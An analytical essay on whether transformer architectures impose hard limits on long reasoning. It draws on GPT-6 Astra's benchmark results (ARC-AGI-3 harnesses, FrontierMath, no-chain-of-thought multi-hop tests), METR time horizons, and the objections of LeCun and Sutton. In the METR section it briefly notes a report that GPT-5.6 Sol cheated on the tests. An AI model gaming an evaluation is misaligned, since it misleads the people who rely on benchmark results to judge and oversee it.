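One score at one budget can't show which term is smaller, and neither term is a hard ceiling. Evidence for the bounded view would be a length limit that more tokens, voting and further training all fail to raise. The million-move Tower of Hanoi run is evidence against such a limit for that puzzle, because the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. Guo and colleagues come closest to showing a limit, with a reported horizon of 19 to 31 steps, but they retrained only one small model.

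Success with tools is also weak evidence, because ordinary software then carries out the steps. With notes alone, the transformer has to carry out every step. The written-steps view would have a real problem if a model could solve each step separately but failed on the whole task with all its notes available and plenty of tokens, especially if later models failed at the same length.

Supplying the decomposition also makes a test easier because working out how to split a problem is part of solving it. Splitting the problem is itself a computation, so a chain of thought can in principle do it. If models keep failing to find steps they can carry out, that suggests a weakness in training rather than a hard ceiling, but it would still undermine the claim that written steps are enough in practice.

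### Tests without written steps

Both views accept the limit on a single pass, so forbidding written steps can't decide between them, but it can show how close trained models are to that limit. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, Subramani told GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to answer with their first token. One family of questions is about an airport named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each row below adds a lookup by describing the airport's city less directly.

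| The city that the airport serves | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five lookups and Sol two or three. The test was informal, with 24 prompts and 540 answers per model. Some of the facts are rarer than others, so the steps aren't equally hard. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Early signs that Astra could solve maths problems that take people half an hour, without writing out any steps, had led Subramani to suspect that test questions had leaked into the training data. Newly invented questions made this less likely.

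Even five lookups are few for a network with dozens of layers. Redwood Research has since worked out how to calculate, from a model's design, the serial depth available for unwritten reasoning. Across open-weight models, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years, whereas the time horizon for immediate answers has doubled about once a year. Extra depth therefore probably explains little of the progress, and the earlier models were failing well before they reached a limit set by their layers.

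Astra may be a special case. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, OpenAI used a looped transformer for part of the model, as The Information had first reported. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, thinks this highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said it had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki has also said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which extra ordinary layers could also explain.

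The theorems apply almost unchanged if the number of loops has a fixed maximum. A network that runs 22 layers twice has the depth of a 44-layer network for every input, so a single pass stays inside TC0. A pass could go beyond TC0 only if the number of loops grew with the length of the problem. Loops could still help a great deal in practice. Subramani suggests that running the same layers a second time gives the model another chance to retrieve a memorised fact. Until OpenAI publishes the design, nobody outside the company can say how much of Astra's improvement came from its architecture and how much from its training.

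### Different architectures, equal training

Comparing Astra with another company's model doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the training data and methods also differ. The controlled comparisons are much smaller. Raschka describes one between ordinary transformers and Mixture-of-Recursions, a design that decides how many times each token goes through a shared block of layers. When both used the same amount of training compute, the ordinary transformer did best at the smallest model size. Mixture-of-Recursions caught up in larger models and often did better, but several of the results were very close at the largest amount of training compute.

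The comparison matched computing power but not data, because the looped network skips some work and can process more text with the same compute. It also measured general model quality. To support the bounded view, it would have to show a gap that widens as sequential problems get longer.

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) comes closer to that test. It fine-tuned the same two language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, either to write a chain of thought or to pass intermediate states along inside the network. On state tracking, the second method extended to longer inputs better than written steps did. On school word problems and questions that combine facts, it was faster than written steps and nearly as accurate. We would expect the state-tracking result if the bounded view were right, but also if written steps were harder to learn. Larger models and more training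 could separate these explanations, because the gap on state tracking should shrink if the problem is learning, but not if it is architectural.

### One model, two harnesses

The best-known benchmark for working without tools is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

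| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Both columns use the same weights, so a limit in the architecture can't explain the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The gap comes from what the software lets the model retain, which fits the theory that context management strongly affects what a system can compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum, so retaining earlier moves seems to have mattered more than reasoning longer about the next one.

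OpenAI had found the same effect on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI made the two changes one after the other and reports that each helped, but it gives a score only for both together. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its finding.

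Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, but those scores came from different harnesses. On the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent, Sol 7.8 and Astra 62.7, all in 2026. The games did not change, so this rise counts against the idea that the early scores showed a fixed limit of transformers, unless Astra's undisclosed design made the difference. It is weaker evidence about how accuracy changes with length, because the score measures how few actions a player uses compared with people, and the games don't hold the difficulty of each step constant.

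ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. Nobody had told it to divide the game up this way. This is evidence that a model can work out for itself how to break a problem into parts. It doesn't show how far Astra would have got with notes alone, because the programs did some of the searching.

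### The mathematics record

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and it later solved the only problem in the set that no AI had yet solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98 per cent.

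The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected the collection in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The correction doesn't come close to explaining the rise. A more serious concern is that OpenAI paid for the creation of the original FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*. The funding isn't evidence of contamination, but a test that no developer had funded would be more convincing.

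Testing models on unsolved problems avoids most of the worry about leaked answers. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three more problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Quanta Magazine reported. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* objects that the company hasn't disclosed how many other problems it tried, how much people helped, or what the failures cost. Ten successes in twelve attempts would suggest a much more reliable system than ten in a thousand.

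Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test that counts the failures. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August, each worth a paper in a good journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) reported the first results in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Five systems took the test, and Astra solved two of the conjectures, or 3 per cent.

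At least some of the 66 failures, which a supporter of the bounded view might cite, reflected the model or budget used in September rather than the reach of AI systems in general. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. These newer successes don't disprove the bounded view, because we don't know the architecture of OpenAI's unreleased model or how much computing it used.

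The models had a shell, mathematical software, helper agents, and an offline library of 476,000 papers, so the scores measure whole systems. No model that Epoch AI had evaluated had training data recent enough to include a solution. For future models, the comparison will have to exclude conjectures with published solutions, which already leaves at most 51.

Lean checks that a proof's conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one and that the proof doesn't use an extra axiom. Epoch AI's checker compares each submission with a trusted statement and a list of permitted axioms. Not every announced proof has been checked this way. In November, Zvi mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* a claimed Lean proof, obtained with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. He left any discussion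 of it for later. Without an independent check, that claim can't count as evidence for either view.

### Why METR's time horizons stopped helping

METR's time horizons seem ideal for the last test in the table because they compare successive models on one scale, the length of the software tasks each can complete. The horizon rose steadily for years. But measuring it requires both tasks that a model can complete and longer ones that it can't, and METR is running out of the longer ones.

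METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five take at least 16 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55. For Claude Opus 4.6, Understanding AI gives an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is about eleven months of progress at the 89-day doubling time METR estimated for the period since 2024.

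With so few long tasks, the choice of statistical model matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent language models by up to 20 per cent. In June, METR couldn't give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert discusses this as a case of a model cheating on the tests.

The earlier rise in the horizons is still good evidence that the point of failure moved. The current figures can't show whether it is still moving at the same pace, and if the curve flattened now, that might only mean that the test has too few hard tasks. Even perfect measurements wouldn't isolate the transformer's effect, since the models use tools and their designs change. Human working time is also an imperfect substitute for the number of steps, because a ten-hour task may contain one difficult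 idea and nine hours of routine work.

Newer models have so far added little evidence on these questions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, in which it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If they are right, a fixed budget such as Epoch AI's $300 will buy considerably more reasoning within months, which is another reason to give the date and the price with any claim about what models can't do.

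### World models

Besides his argument about compounding errors, Yann LeCun makes the broader objection that language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change and how an action would affect it. In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposes systems that learn to make such predictions in an abstract form, largely from watching the world, and then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

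The circuit theorems are irrelevant to this claim. They limit how much sequential computation a network can do, but what a network represents depends on its data and training objective. A network inside TC0 may contain an excellent model of how objects fall, and being outside TC0 doesn't guarantee that a recurrent network has one. LeCun objects mainly to training a model to predict text, and one of his own alternatives, Meta's V-JEPA, uses transformers to learn by predicting hidden parts of videos.

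If LeCun is right, language models will do badly on tasks that depend on consequences text rarely describes, such as handling an unfamiliar object. A system trained to predict what happens next in the world will also need less experience to learn such tasks. Researchers could test this by giving both systems equal data and the same new machine to operate. If the text-trained model learned as quickly and predicted the results of its actions as accurately, that would count heavily against LeCun's view.

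ARC-AGI-3 offers a partial test. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, how they affected one another, and which actions to take in what order. In the maze game with guards, it also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of the levels. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong claim that language models can't model an unfamiliar environment and plan in it. But the games reach the model as text, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most physical situations. The narrower claim that language models can't do this in the physical world could therefore still be true.

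### Learning after training

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a different objection in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Language models learn to predict what people would say, and their weights stay fixed after training, whereas animals and people keep learning from the results of their actions. Sutton expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models.

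Sutton's objection to frozen weights doesn't follow from the circuit theorems either. A transformer whose weights were updated every night would still be inside TC0 on a single pass, and a recurrent network with frozen weights would have the defect Sutton describes. Frozen weights also can't create a hard ceiling by themselves, because a fixed model with unlimited storage can in principle carry out any computation, including running a learning algorithm and storing what it learns. That would be extremely slow for a language model, so Sutton's objection is best read as a claim about efficiency.

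Researchers could test Sutton's case by giving a model with frozen weights a job that takes a person a year to master and letting it keep notes. If Sutton is right, the model should improve at first, then level off as the lessons become too numerous or too hard to put into words, while a system that updates its weights goes on improving. If the frozen model kept pace for the whole year, Sutton's case would be much weaker. The harness would have to preserve the notes, unlike the software that deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and largely caused its failure to learn from one move to the next. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can learn a game from few actions within a single session, but a game is far too short to test what happens over a year.
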